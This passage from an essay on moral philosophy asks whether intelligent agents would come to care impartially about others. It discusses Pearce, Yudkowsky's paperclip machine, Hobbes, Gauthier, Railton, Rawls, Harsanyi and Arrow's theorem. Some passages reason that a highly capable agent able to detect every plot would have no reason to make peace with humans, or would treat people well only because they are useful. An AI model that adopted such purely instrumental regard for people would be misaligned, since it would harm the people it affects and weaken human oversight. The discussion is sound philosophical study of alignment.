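They could reply that careful reflection confirms that pain is bad. But Sidgwick thought it confirmed egoism, and many parents would say it confirms putting their own children first. They could also start from the conviction that pain is bad and refuse to give it up, but then a defender of partiality may do the same with her own convictions. Or they could deny that there are objective facts about value for evolution to obscure, but then the evolutionary argument would no longer count against partiality. Kahane concludes that they cannot discredit partiality without also discrediting the badness of pain. This seems right about the replies he considers at length, all of which would help both beliefs equally.

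A more promising reply, which Kahane discusses in a footnote, is that people may know pain is bad because they feel it, whereas nobody can feel that their own children matter more from the point of view of the universe. Kahane answers that people learn what a pain is like by feeling it, and that it is unclear what it would mean to feel its objective badness as well.

An agent with no evolutionary past would have no inherited bias towards itself or its relatives, so on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view it should find universal benevolence easier to accept than people do. But it would also have no inherited conviction that pain is bad. If it had never felt pain either, it might accept the principle of universal benevolence but have nothing to apply it to.

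### From representing suffering to caring about it

In 2013, commenters on Luke Muehlhauser's *Decision Theory FAQ* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, argued about the importance of feeling. Normative decision theory studies what a perfectly rational agent would choose, and one of the FAQ's examples was Jane, who chooses a hamburger. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to end suffering in all animals, objected that Jane was not ideally rational. He argued that a cow's wish not to have its throat cut is much stronger than Jane's wish for a burger, and that Jane ignores the stronger wish only because she can't feel it.

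One of Pearce's arguments resembles Nagel's. Jane may know that tomorrow she will badly want not to have a hangover, and still have another drink because her present wish is more vivid. Pearce argued that if vividness is a bad reason to favour the drink, it is also a bad reason to favour the burger. But the egoist can reply, as he did to Nagel, that the hangover will be Jane's own. Another commenter replied that decision theorists use "rational" to mean getting what one wants, whatever that is. Pearce accepted that people could define the word that way but saw no reason to.

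His other argument was that an agent which fully represented the cow's terror would know what the terror is like for the cow, and that nobody could know this and remain indifferent. He mentioned mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. A person who felt everyone's pain in this way could not run a slaughterhouse, because it would be like harming himself. On this view, a bully who enjoys his victim's panic has misrepresented it, since there is nothing enjoyable about panic.

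Yudkowsky replied that his paperclip machine would know the secrets of a person's heart if it needed them to make more paperclips, but would be unmoved because facts about hearts are not facts about the number of paperclips. He likewise knew exactly why a villain in his own fiction wanted to kill people, without acquiring any wish to kill them himself. A commenter called Kyre imagined a "cow Satan" who has studied cows for centuries, has virtually experienced being slaughtered, and gives the cow's preference a weight of zero. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, a collection of his comments, Pearce (2014) maintains that no such being is possible.

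Yudkowsky and Pearce disagree partly about what "understand" means. Yudkowsky meant being able to predict and explain, while Pearce meant knowing an experience from the inside. Pearce granted that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves, and can know that his victims suffer. He also allowed that a "narrow" superintelligence with no insight into experience might turn people into paperclips. Bostrom's thesis concerns skill at prediction and planning, so such a superintelligence would be an example of what he meant.

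Even if Pearce is right that one cannot fully know agony without feeling it, an agent needs more than that feeling to have impartial concern. The agony has to come with a wish for it to stop. It usually does, but patients on morphine sometimes say that they still feel pain and no longer mind it, and Pearce noted that drugs can produce bliss without desire. The wish also has to influence what the agent does. A machine might simulate a cow so accurately that the simulation suffers, but the machine's plans will not change unless something connects the simulated cow's wishes to the machine's planning.

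The agent's wish to end pain must also be about the other's pain rather than its own. An agent that suffers because it represents a cow's pain can end its own suffering by no longer representing the cow's, just as someone distressed by a crying child can close the window. Pearce could reply that the agent would then no longer be fully informed. That is true, but it shows only that the agent has a motive for ignorance, not that it cares about the cow.

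Finally, even an agent that cares about both Jane and the cow needs a way to choose between them. Pearce proposed that it should satisfy the stronger preference, whoever has it. This principle of impartiality is attractive, but it is not one of the facts about what Jane and the cow feel. Someone could know exactly how strong two preferences are and still side with the weaker one because it is her own, without being wrong about either preference.

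### Bargaining with an agent that doesn't care

An agent with no concern for others may still need their help. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant fear of attack, so even entirely selfish people have reason to accept rules that keep the peace, provided others accept them too. He also considered a "fool" who breaks his agreements whenever doing so benefits him. He argued that people will not knowingly admit such a man to the alliances he needs to stay alive, so he can survive only if they admit him by mistake.

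The *Decision Theory FAQ* retells a case of Parfit's in which the fool could not hope to avoid being found out. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything that will be worse for him. The driver can see that he won't pay once he is home, because paying will then be worse for him, and leaves him in the desert. The man would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would be better for him.

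The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps fair agreements with people who seem likely to keep them too, because others can often tell who is trustworthy and will choose them as partners. He judged fairness by comparing what each person gives up with the most they could have hoped to gain from the bargain. A fair bargain makes the largest of these proportionate sacrifices as small as possible. Someone who contributes nothing has no claim to any of the gains, and so has nothing to give up.

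Railton drew a related distinction in the last of his 2022 Oxford lectures, using the example of self-driving cars. A car joining a motorway sees a gap open in front of another vehicle, whose driver may be letting it in or may just be slow to speed up. To merge safely, the car has to work out what other drivers intend, show them what it intends, and sometimes give way. A critic might say that such a car would only be maximizing its own reward. Railton replied that a car guided by rational self-interest would not drive well enough. Self-interested agents who learn from experience settle into a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, although everyone might gain if they all changed together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A successful car would have to be what he calls a reasonable agent, an idea he credits to Hobbes and Hume. It would respond to other people's risks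 and needs in the way we hope a moral agent would.

Railton's earlier essay describes more fully the disposition this requires. As Railton reads Hobbes, strangers can cooperate if they are willing to make the first move without a guarantee and to return cooperation when they receive it. This willingness goes beyond calculating the advantage in each case. But it concerns how an agent treats possible partners, and an agent can also hurt those who are not possible partners.

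Suppose a man has passed out on an empty road at night. He can't signal, give way or retaliate. If the agent driving the approaching car cares about harm, it will stop. If it only cooperates with those who cooperate, it has no reason to stop unless someone else would punish it for driving on.

In his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to retaliate effectively if mistreated. He thought that humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply to them. Hume could say that people should treat them gently because he thought people have sympathy as well as self-interest. Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from self-interest, accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

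The bargain can cover some of those who have nothing to offer. A dying patient with no money may have a daughter who insists on good care for him as part of her own bargain, though this relies on her concern for him. Healthy people may also agree to look after the dying because they expect to be dying themselves one day. But no healthy adult will ever be a baby born with a fatal disease, or a cow, so this kind of insurance doesn't protect such babies or cows. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton pointed out that people don't need to appeal to any particular person's interests to defend arrangements from which everyone gains, but "everyone" here means only the parties to the arrangement.

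The bargaining route also becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more capable. Hobbes thought that people have to make peace because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others. An agent clever enough to detect every plot, and able to do for itself whatever humans might do for it, would have no such reason to make peace with them.

### Whether intelligence and concern develop together

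Railton does not claim that intelligence logically guarantees concern for others. Railton's case for thinking that the two develop together has six steps:

1. People have to trust their own senses and memory before they have any evidence that these are reliable, because all such evidence comes through the senses and memory.
2. Learning from other people requires the same kind of default trust. An infant who waited for proof that adults were reliable would miss the very experiences that could show her which adults to trust.
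3. This trust can last only if others often reward it. A language, for example, is useful only while enough people speak it sincerely and helpfully. A community of learners therefore needs members who cooperate by default, even with strangers.
4. Much of what people think of as an individual's intelligence comes from belonging to such a community.
5. To learn from people and work with them, a child has to represent their beliefs, goals and trustworthiness accurately. These representations must be non-egocentric, meaning that the child does not draw them from her own position or interests. Moral judgement uses the same representations.
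6. The ability to detect and respond to morally relevant features therefore develops along with general intelligence, and is "not easily removed without serious impairment" of the rest.

The point about the senses and memory needs no experimental support. How far infants trust other people is much less obvious and is a question for psychologists. Game theorists have shown that a disposition to cooperate can spread through a population and resist exploiters, but only observation can show whether human societies work that way. The importance of social learning also has to be established by evidence. Railton cites evidence that two-year-old children solve problems individually about as well as chimpanzees of the same age. Unlike even adult chimpanzees, the children spontaneously join in shared tasks and share the rewards, and he thinks this difference explains much of what humans go on to achieve.

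There is good evidence that animals can represent the world non-egocentrically, but this ability falls short of concern. In the Oxford lecture, Railton described experiments in which rats map a maze independently of where they are in it, which lets them plan short cuts they have never taken. Monkeys keep track of how other monkeys treat third parties. But a completely selfish monkey would also want that information, because it helps in choosing allies. Like the hospital system's forecasts of pain, the monkey's record of who hurts whom does not require concern for those who are hurt.

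The claim that removing moral responsiveness would damage intelligence is the least secure. Railton cites studies in which psychopaths show poor attention and impulse control. But he accepts that "Machiavellian" people, who manipulate others for their own ends, can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. He replies that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building and maintaining one. He is probably right that a society made up entirely of manipulators would learn very little. But with this reply he concedes that an individual can be intelligent without much concern for others, so long as other people cooperate.

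An agent may also need things to learn that it does not need afterwards. A child may have to trust people to learn to speak, but an adult who becomes cold and cynical does not forget how to talk. Railton would answer that adults still need other people's help to learn, and need more of it as their projects grow. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with other people, but someone who is good at pretending can often do that without caring about them.

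Railton notes that language programs can learn the structure of a language from large bodies of text. Millions of people had to cooperate to produce that text, by talking sincerely and teaching one another. A program that learns from it benefits from their cooperation without having to earn anyone's trust. Whether the program also picks up their concern for one another depends on what it learns from the text and how its makers train it afterwards, so argument cannot settle the question.

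Even if Railton's argument is sound, an agent could meet its requirements with much less than impartial concern. He asks readers to imagine self-driving cars that pool their data instead of each keeping its data for its own advantage. The cars that pool would learn faster, but a company could build a fleet that shared all its data and counted pedestrians' deaths only as a legal risk.

Human communities have also limited their concern to their own members. Railton acknowledges that as children grow more socially sophisticated, they come to favour people they see as part of their own group, though he doubts that this preference is fixed from birth. The scholars of ancient Athens taught, corrected and trusted one another in a city that depended on slaves. Their cooperation supported major intellectual work without requiring them to count a slave's suffering equally with their own.

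None of this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom says that a brilliant and indifferent agent is logically possible, while Railton says that an agent which learned as humans do would be unlikely to turn out that way. Railton also hopes that machines with superhuman intelligence would see the value of cooperation for themselves. He suggests that humans are worth more as partners than "as peons or fodder", because a society that shares its knowledge and effort will probably learn more in the long run than one in which a few dominate the rest. He admits that this is speculation. If he is right, such a machine would have a reason to treat people well, but only because their cooperation is useful to it. The cost-cutting hospital had the same kind of reason for sterilizing its instruments.

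## Thought experiments about impartiality

An agent can care about other people for their own sake and still care far more about some than others. For example, a surgeon who would do anything for her daughter but very little for a stranger has non-instrumental concern that is not impartial. Whether morality requires more of her depends on what "impartial" means, and philosophers use the word in at least three senses.

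### Equal weight, equal standing and consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) begins with Gert's broad definition. A person is impartial towards a group in some respect if which members gain or lose does not affect what she does in that respect. On this definition, impartiality is always relative to a group and a respect. A professor may be impartial among her five children when she looks after them, and among job candidates when she sits on a hiring committee, while preferring her own children to everyone else's. Impartiality in this sense can also be wrong. If a father promises an heirloom to one of his two sons and then tosses a coin to decide who gets it, he treats them impartially but breaks his promise.

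One narrower kind of impartiality is equal weight, which means that a gain or loss counts the same in every decision, no matter who receives it. Under this standard, the surgeon must take an extra shift if it would do strangers slightly more good than an evening at home would do her and her daughter.

Equal standing requires the reasons behind rules to treat everyone as equally important, but the rules may still let the surgeon go home. A rule that gives staff evenings with their children could be good for people in general, since most patients have jobs and families too.

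Consistency, or treating like cases alike, is not enough for the claim about the moral point of view, since Hare's fanatic and the cost-cutting hospital system are both consistent.

Requiring equal weight for everyone's interests is too strict, because it would place most parents and most deontologists outside the moral point of view, along with the surgeon whenever she went home early. Cottingham's *Impartiality* (1998) describes a tradition stemming from Kant that bases impartiality on fairness and equal respect, and tends to leave open how much partiality is permitted. Railton wanted criteria that rival theories could share, so the claim should not exclude this tradition. Equal standing seems to be the right requirement, but it also has to hold for cases in which any impartial justification seems out of place.

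### The archbishop and the chambermaid

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher William Godwin imagined that he could rescue only one of two people from a burning building: a chambermaid or Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who was just conceiving his book *Telemachus*. Godwin would save Fénelon, because the book would cure thousands of readers of errors and vices that made them unhappy, and those readers would go on to help others. He thought the answer would be the same if the chambermaid were his wife or mother, because the pronoun "my" had no magic that could overturn the truth.

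Godwin thinks Fénelon's life matters more because of the good his book will do its readers, not because an archbishop's life matters more in itself. Suppose Fénelon and the chambermaid each have forty good years left, and the book will do each of 10,000 readers as much good as two extra days of life. The readers' gains add up to almost 55 years, which is more than the chambermaid's forty. Godwin would not have measured the good in days, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) notes that he tied utility so closely to truth and wisdom that his theory looks more like perfectionism, which values the development of human excellence, than like utilitarianism.

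A person can be impartial without adding up gains in this way. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that different people's losses do not combine into one overall loss. If a lifeguard could save either one swimmer or five others, Taurek would have him toss a coin, which gives all six an even chance. Godwin would tell the lifeguard something very different, but neither philosopher would let him favour his friends.

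The archbishop therefore distracts from the question of whether the word "my" matters morally. A cleaner case would be a choice between saving two chambermaids of the same age and usefulness, each with a son who would grieve for her, where one of the sons is Godwin. If he gives everyone's interests equal weight, he has no reason to save his own mother first. That is harder to accept than his original verdict, because saving her no longer deprives the archbishop's readers of anything.

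Singer has argued since 1972 that people in rich countries face a choice every day like the one in Godwin's fire, because money they spend on their families could save strangers' lives. Godwin later softened his view, writing in the preface to his novel *St Leon* (1799) that private affections are compatible with a strong sense of justice.

### One thought too many

In another case, a man sees two people drowning, one of them his wife, and can save only one. The American legal philosopher Charles Fried had argued that the man may save his wife. As Callcut explains it, impartial considerations favour neither person, so luck may decide, and it was luck that this man was on deck and not the stranger's spouse. The British philosopher Bernard Williams agreed that the man should save his wife but disliked the argument. Williams said she might hope that her husband's only thought would be that she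 was his wife. If he also thinks that morality permits men to save their wives in situations of this kind, he has had "one thought too many".

Godwin's fire counts against equal weight. Williams's example also threatens equal standing, because rules with an impartial justification could easily let the man save his wife, and the justification itself sounds wrong. How wrong it sounds depends partly on when he thinks of it. A man who stops at the rail to consult his principles fails his wife and delays the rescue, but one who dives in at once and decides years later that husbands may do this has hardly betrayed anyone.

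The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks this reply is too easy. She argues that a loving husband, even when he reflects calmly, need not commit to saving his wife only on the condition that it is morally permissible. Williams also had a deeper worry. He thought attachments like this one give people their reason to go on living. If morality could require a man to give up such an attachment at any time, he might be left with no reason to care about morality either.

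### Replies to the partiality objection

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes two husbands. When a friend praises John's devotion to his wife Anne, John says that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs best. Anne might be hurt to hear this. When Juan is praised for his devotion to his wife Linda, he says that he loves her and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When the friend then asks about needier people, Juan adds that the world is better for having marriages like theirs.

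Railton explains the difference by separating a test of right action from a method of making decisions. Objective consequentialism is the test, under which the right act is the available one that in fact does the most good. Subjective consequentialism is the method of trying to work out which act that is whenever one has a choice. Juan can accept the test and reject the method. Similarly, a tennis player obsessed with winning may play better once he learns to love the game for its own sake. Juan acts out of love for Linda, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

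Railton accepts an awkward consequence of this, which is that someone may be right to have a character that sometimes leads them to do the wrong thing knowingly. Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she is feeling low, and he pays for an extra trip to see her with money that could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Even counting her unhappiness, the well might have done more good, and if so, the trip was wrong. But a man who could have stayed at home and donated the money might be colder and do less good over his whole life.

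Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue against this reply that the condition on which Juan stays with Linda alienates him from her, even if he never thinks about it. Railton had partly anticipated this objection by pointing out that people can care about someone for her own sake without caring unconditionally. He is right about some conditions. Linda need not mind, for example, that Juan would leave her if she became a murderer. She has more reason to mind if he would try to become a different kind of man as soon as doing so was likely to bring slightly more good to strangers, and his commitment to leading the life with the best consequences seems to imply that he would.

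*The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* quotes a related objection from Williams. Dispositions such as Juan's love can serve their purpose in the theory only if he sees the world from inside them, rather than seeing them as useful instruments. *The Alienation Objection* describes another reply, that utilitarians can care directly about each particular person rather than about an abstract total. This answers the complaint that they treat people as containers for welfare, but not a wife's complaint that her husband cares about her no more than about anyone else.

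In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed changing the theory to give everyone a prerogative to favour their own projects. People may always do what is best overall, but they do not have to when it would require too great a sacrifice. An act that falls short of the best is permissible if the shortfall is no more than *M* times what the agent would lose by doing the best act. Suppose that Juan's trip leaves the world 20 units worse off than the well would, and that he would lose 3 units by giving up the trip. If *M* is 10, he may go, because 20 is less than 30, but if *M* is 5, he must pay for the well, because 20 is more than 15.

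The idea of impartiality does not determine how large *M* should be. The philosopher Shelly Kagan also objected that the same arithmetic permits harming people. If Juan gains 3 units by robbing a stranger who loses 20, the shortfall is 17, and with *M* at 10 he may rob the stranger unless a separate rule forbids it. A prerogative is also only a permission, so it cannot explain why a husband who swam past his wife to save a stranger would have wronged her.

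Brad Hooker defends a third approach, in which people impartially choose rules that require some partiality. If parents look after their own children, nearly every child has someone who knows what she needs. This justification does not cover orphans, so anyone who relies on it must also support some arrangement for them, whereas a parent who says only "because she's mine" takes on no such commitment.

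Other philosophers think partiality needs no impartial justification. Niko Kolodny traces special duties to the value of the relationship. Simon Keller traces them to the loved person herself, and says the relationship explains why her needs give reasons to this parent or friend in particular. Nagel holds that morality has both partial and impartial elements and that neither reduces to the other. These are obviously moral views, so the claim should require only that equal standing be one part of a moral outlook, not that every favour a parent does a child have an impartial justification.

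The man on the deck can meet that requirement and still save his wife without hesitating. Whether he meets it depends on how he regards the stranger. He should throw the stranger a rope if he has one, accept that the stranger's spouse would have saved the stranger instead, and recognise that the stranger's death is as great a loss as his wife's would have been, though not to him. If he thinks that nothing bad happened to the stranger, he lacks impartial concern, even if he consistently applies the rule that husbands save their wives.

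### The impartial spectator

Giving people equal standing still leaves conflicts between them to settle. Philosophers have devised procedures for settling these conflicts, but the procedures can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a hospital can either save Ruth's leg or spare forty other patients a week of pain each, but not both. Losing the leg would reduce Ruth's welfare by 30 units, and a week of pain would reduce each other patient's by 1. All 41 are otherwise equally well off.

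Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thought that people correct their self-love by looking at a conflict through the eyes of an imagined third person with no particular connection to either side. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth used a similar figure to explain what moral judgements mean. On his account, calling an act right means that an ideal observer who knew every relevant nonmoral fact and had no particular interests or emotions would approve of it.

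An agent using this procedure needs to know how each option would affect everyone. For Smith's version, it must also imagine what those effects would be like for them. But an agent could know all this about Ruth and the forty without knowing which treatment the observer would favour. The philosopher Richard Brandt doubted that a purely disinterested being would support any moral system. The cost-cutting hospital system comes uncomfortably close to Firth's description, since it forecasts perfectly and has no favourites or feelings.

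A defender can add compassion and wisdom to the description. Anyone using the procedure must then already know what a wise and compassionate person would decide, and if "ideal" just means "always judges correctly", the account is circular.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

The American philosopher John Rawls used ignorance, rather than sympathy, to model impartiality. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), self-interested people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they are, what position they hold or what they think makes a life good. They therefore can't rig the principles in their own favour. Rawls thought they would choose extensive equal liberties for all, and then allow only inequalities that benefit the worst off.

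The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device but had the chooser assume an equal chance of occupying each position. If there are *n* positions with welfare levels *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, her expected welfare is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average, so she picks whatever makes the average highest. (Harsanyi also had a separate argument for adding up welfare, a theorem that does not need the veil.)

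Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of occupying each of the 41 positions in the hospital. Her expected loss is 40/41, or about 0.98 units, if Ruth's leg is saved and 30/41, or about 0.73, if the forty are treated, so she treats the forty. Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, not for single treatments, but a chooser who shared his concern for the worst position would save the leg, because losing 30 is worse than losing 1. He argued that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities and should not gamble with their lives, while Harsanyi thought equal chances were the natural assumption. Both choosers are impartial, since neither knows who she is, so we cannot choose between them on grounds of impartiality.

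Harsanyi's chooser must know how good each life is for the person living it, given that person's tastes, and must be able to compare all these levels on one scale. Rawls's choosers need only general knowledge of how societies work and of who would get how much of the things that are useful in almost any life, such as income and liberty.

Neither procedure requires the chooser to care about anyone else. The cost-cutting hospital system could work out what someone behind the veil would choose and then go back to minimizing cost. The exercise may influence people more, and psychologists have tested whether it changes their decisions.

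### Taking each position in turn

Hare's argument in *Moral Thinking* also gives a procedure in which the agent imagines herself in each person's position in turn, then weighs all their preferences as if they were her own. If the strength of the patients' preferences matches their losses, she weighs one loss of 30 against forty losses of 1, which total 40, and treats the forty patients.

This takes more information than either version of the veil. The agent must know what everyone wants, how strongly they want it and what it is like to want it. Hare gave his ideal reasoner superhuman powers and called it an archangel. A human surgeon who tries to imagine being Ruth may only be imagining himself with a bad leg. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman pointed out that even someone who succeeded could not independently confirm that they had. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that people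 in different social positions can never fully adopt one another's point of view.

Even with perfect information, the procedure treats 41 people as if they were one. A woman may sensibly accept one large loss to avoid forty small ones, because she benefits from the trade, but Ruth would lose her leg and get nothing in return. Rawls was objecting to this sort of reasoning when he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

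Williams, who called Hare's ideal reasoner the World Agent, doubted that detachment could lead to action. According to *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, he argued that a self that stood back from all its desires would have no reason to satisfy any of them, because it would treat them only as data.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's thought experiment, people know who they are but are not assumed to be selfish. They want to find rules they can justify to one another. Scanlon wrote in 1982 that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement.

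The agent needs to know what each person would bear under a proposed rule, and what others would bear under the alternatives. It then compares objections one person at a time. Ruth can object that she would lose a leg under the rule. None of the forty has an objection as serious, and because the agent does not add their objections together, the hospital saves her leg.

The test is harder to apply when everyone's objection is equally strong. Each of Taurek's five swimmers has the same complaint about drowning as the sixth, so it is unclear why the lifeguard should save the five. Scanlon later replied that if the lifeguard would toss a coin whether one person or five were on the other side, the extra four could complain that their lives had made no difference to the decision. This is a good reason to save the five, but it is hard to distinguish from adding up complaints.

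The word "reasonably" is a bigger difficulty. If an objection is reasonable only when the act is wrong, the test is circular, so the agent needs an independent sense of which burdens matter and how much. It also needs a motive to take part, and the wish to justify oneself to other people is already close to the concern that the claim describes. An agent without that concern could not take part sincerely.

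### Who the others are

Gert defines impartiality towards a group but does not say who belongs to the group. A procedure can be perfectly fair to its participants while ignoring everyone else, which the economist Amartya Sen calls closed impartiality. Rawls's veil hides a person's place in her society but does not correct prejudices about foreigners that the whole society shares. Rawls suggested a second veil, for representatives of different societies. Sen prefers Smith's spectator because Smith insisted on considering how things look to people far away.

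Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests covers every being that has interests and gives the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. It does not require equal treatment. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer imagines finding two earthquake victims when he has only two shots of morphine. One has a crushed leg and is in agony, and the other has a gashed thigh and is in much less pain. Giving them one shot each would be equal treatment, but giving both to the person with the crushed leg would relieve more pain.

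Singer follows Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, in holding that any creature able to suffer has an interest in not suffering, so a mouse has this interest but a stone does not. His principle gives equal weight only to similar interests, so it does not give chickens a vote, since they have no interest in voting. Applying the principle requires knowing how much a given treatment hurts each animal. A slap that would make a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, so the fair comparison is with a blow that hurts the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. Whether a machine with no feelings could be benefited depends on what counts as a benefit.

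A common argument for extending impartial concern to animals starts from people with severe cognitive disabilities. Some of these people are no more intelligent than a pig, yet almost everyone would be appalled at eating them. If intelligence doesn't explain why we treat pigs differently, it is hard to find something else about pigs that does.

Williams and Scanlon both reply that the explanation is a relationship. Scanlon says that being born to humans is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans, and that this is no more a prejudice than recognising any other tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this resembles the view that people have special duties to distant relatives. The comparison gives Scanlon only limited support. A man's tie to his wife can explain why he saves her first, but not why he would ignore the stranger's drowning. Similarly,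 a tie to other humans could justify saving a child before a pig without showing that the pig's pain counts for nothing.

Being born later seems no better a reason for someone to count less than being born abroad is. But future people raise a different problem because, as Parfit emphasised, present choices affect who will be born. If a country burns all its coal, people will move, meet and have children differently, and after two centuries everyone living there may be someone who would not otherwise have existed. None of them could then say that the policy had made them worse off, even if their lives were much harder than the lives of the people who would have existed instead.

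Giving people equal weight also does not determine how many people there should be, because two versions of Harsanyi's thought experiment can treat everyone they count equally and still lead to different choices. Suppose one policy leads to 1,000 people with 10 units of welfare each and another to 3,000 people with 5 each. If Harsanyi's chooser is certain to exist, she prefers the smaller population. If she is instead one of 3,000 possible people, and never existing counts as zero, the smaller population gives her a one-in-three chance of 10 units, worth about 3.3 on average, so she prefers the larger one, which guarantees her 5.

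Rawls's choosers all belong to the same generation but do not know which one. Selfish choosers could agree to save nothing for later generations, since their decision cannot change what earlier generations left them. To avoid this, Rawls assumed in 1971 that the choosers care about their descendants, which adds some concern for others to a procedure that otherwise relies on self-interest.

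## Formal theory of distribution

In the choice between Ruth's leg and the forty other patients, we were given welfare figures that aren't available for real patients. An agent that cares how welfare is distributed has to represent how well off each person would be under each option and compare those levels between people. It must do both before it can apply a social welfare function, which is a rule that ranks the options from best to worst based on the welfare of everyone affected.

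### Three patients and four rules

Suppose a hospital has three plans for treating Dora, Emil and Farah. Their welfare under each plan, in that order, would be:

- A = (36, 1, 0)
- B = (16, 9, 4)
- C = (7, 7, 7)

For now, we assume that all nine figures are on a single scale, where 0 is a life with as much good in it as bad.

Utilitarians add up the figures and choose the largest total. Prioritarians first apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each figure and then add, so an extra unit counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. Under maximin, the best plan is the one whose worst-off person has the most. Leximin uses the same test but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

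| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 37 | 29 | 21 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 7 | 9 | about 7.94 | B |
| Maximin (lowest figure) | 0 | 4 | 7 | C |
| Leximin (lowest figure first) | 0 | 4 | 7 | C |

An agent could know all nine figures, care about all three patients and still not know which plan to choose. Deciding to be a prioritarian would not settle the choice either. If the agent raised each figure to the power 0.9 instead of taking the square root, it would choose A, and with a sufficiently concave function it would choose C.

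### What each rule has to compare

People can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Sen applied this idea to welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that, in his framework, a rule must rank the options the same way for two sets of welfare figures if they contain the same information.

If the agent can compare only levels, it can tell that Emil under plan B is better off than Farah under plan C, but not by how much. It may then replace every figure with its square root, since that keeps all nine in the same order. Plan C is still best under maximin, but the totals are now 7, 9 and about 7.94, so the utilitarian switches from A to B. Comparisons of levels are therefore enough to apply maximin and leximin, but not to rank plans by their sums.

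The sum needs a common unit for gains and losses. A utilitarian prefers A to B because Dora would lose 20 from a switch to B, while Emil and Farah would gain only 12 between them. The ranking doesn't depend on their levels. If the agent adds 100 to Farah's figure under all three plans, every total rises by 100 and A still has the highest total. But maximin would now choose B, because Farah would no longer be the worst off.

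The square-root rule needs levels, a common unit and a genuine zero. If the agent adds 100 to everybody's figures under every plan, the scores become about 31.7, 31.4 and 31.0, and the rule favours A instead of B. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes another family of prioritarian rules that doesn't need the zero. These rules rank plans by the sum of −*e*^(−*γw*), where *w* is a person's welfare and *γ* sets how strongly the rule favours the worse off. Adding 100 to everyone's welfare doesn't change these rankings, but doubling everyone's figures can.

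These requirements are less demanding than they sound, because rough comparisons are often enough. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), points out that nobody needs a precise scale to see that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Rough figures can also be enough in the case of the three patients. If the agent suspects that its figures understate Emil's and Farah's gains, perhaps by as much as half, it can compare the options using a range. In a move from A to C, Dora loses 29 and the other two together gain between 13 and 26, so a utilitarian can still rank A above C. In a move from A to B, Dora loses 20 and the other two gain between 12 and 24, so the utilitarian can't rank A and B.

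### Arrow's theorem

In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that comparisons of welfare between people had no scientific basis, because every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind". That left them with only each person's own ranking of the options, the kind of information voters put on a ranked ballot.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, no rule for ranking them from people's rankings alone can meet four conditions. The rule must produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank it higher. How the rule ranks two options may depend only on how people rank those two. And there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always win.

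Suppose three people are dividing a cake of six slices, and each wants as many slices as possible. They can divide it as X = (3, 2, 1), Y = (1, 3, 2) or Z = (2, 1, 3). Two of the three prefer Y to X, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer X to Z, so each division loses to another by majority vote.

Suppose that some other rule lets the first two people get their way whenever they agree. Both prefer X to Z, so the rule puts X above Z. If it also puts Y above Z, the second person gets her way against both of the others. If it doesn't, Y is no higher than Z and so must be below X, and the first person gets his way against both of the others. Since the ranking of two options can depend only on how people rank those two, whoever won will win again whenever everyone's preferences between those two are the same as they are here. The full proof starts with the whole group, uses this kind of reasoning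 to narrow it to a single person, and then extends that person's power to every pair of options.

If more cake increases welfare to the same degree for each of them, an agent that could compare their welfare levels would call all three divisions equally good, because each gives one person three slices, another two and another one. An agent that has only their rankings cannot know this. Rankings also leave out how much is at stake. Dora would rank the hospital's plans in the same order if her welfare under them were 7.2, 7.1 and 7, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat her in the same way whether moving to C takes away almost all her welfare or almost none.

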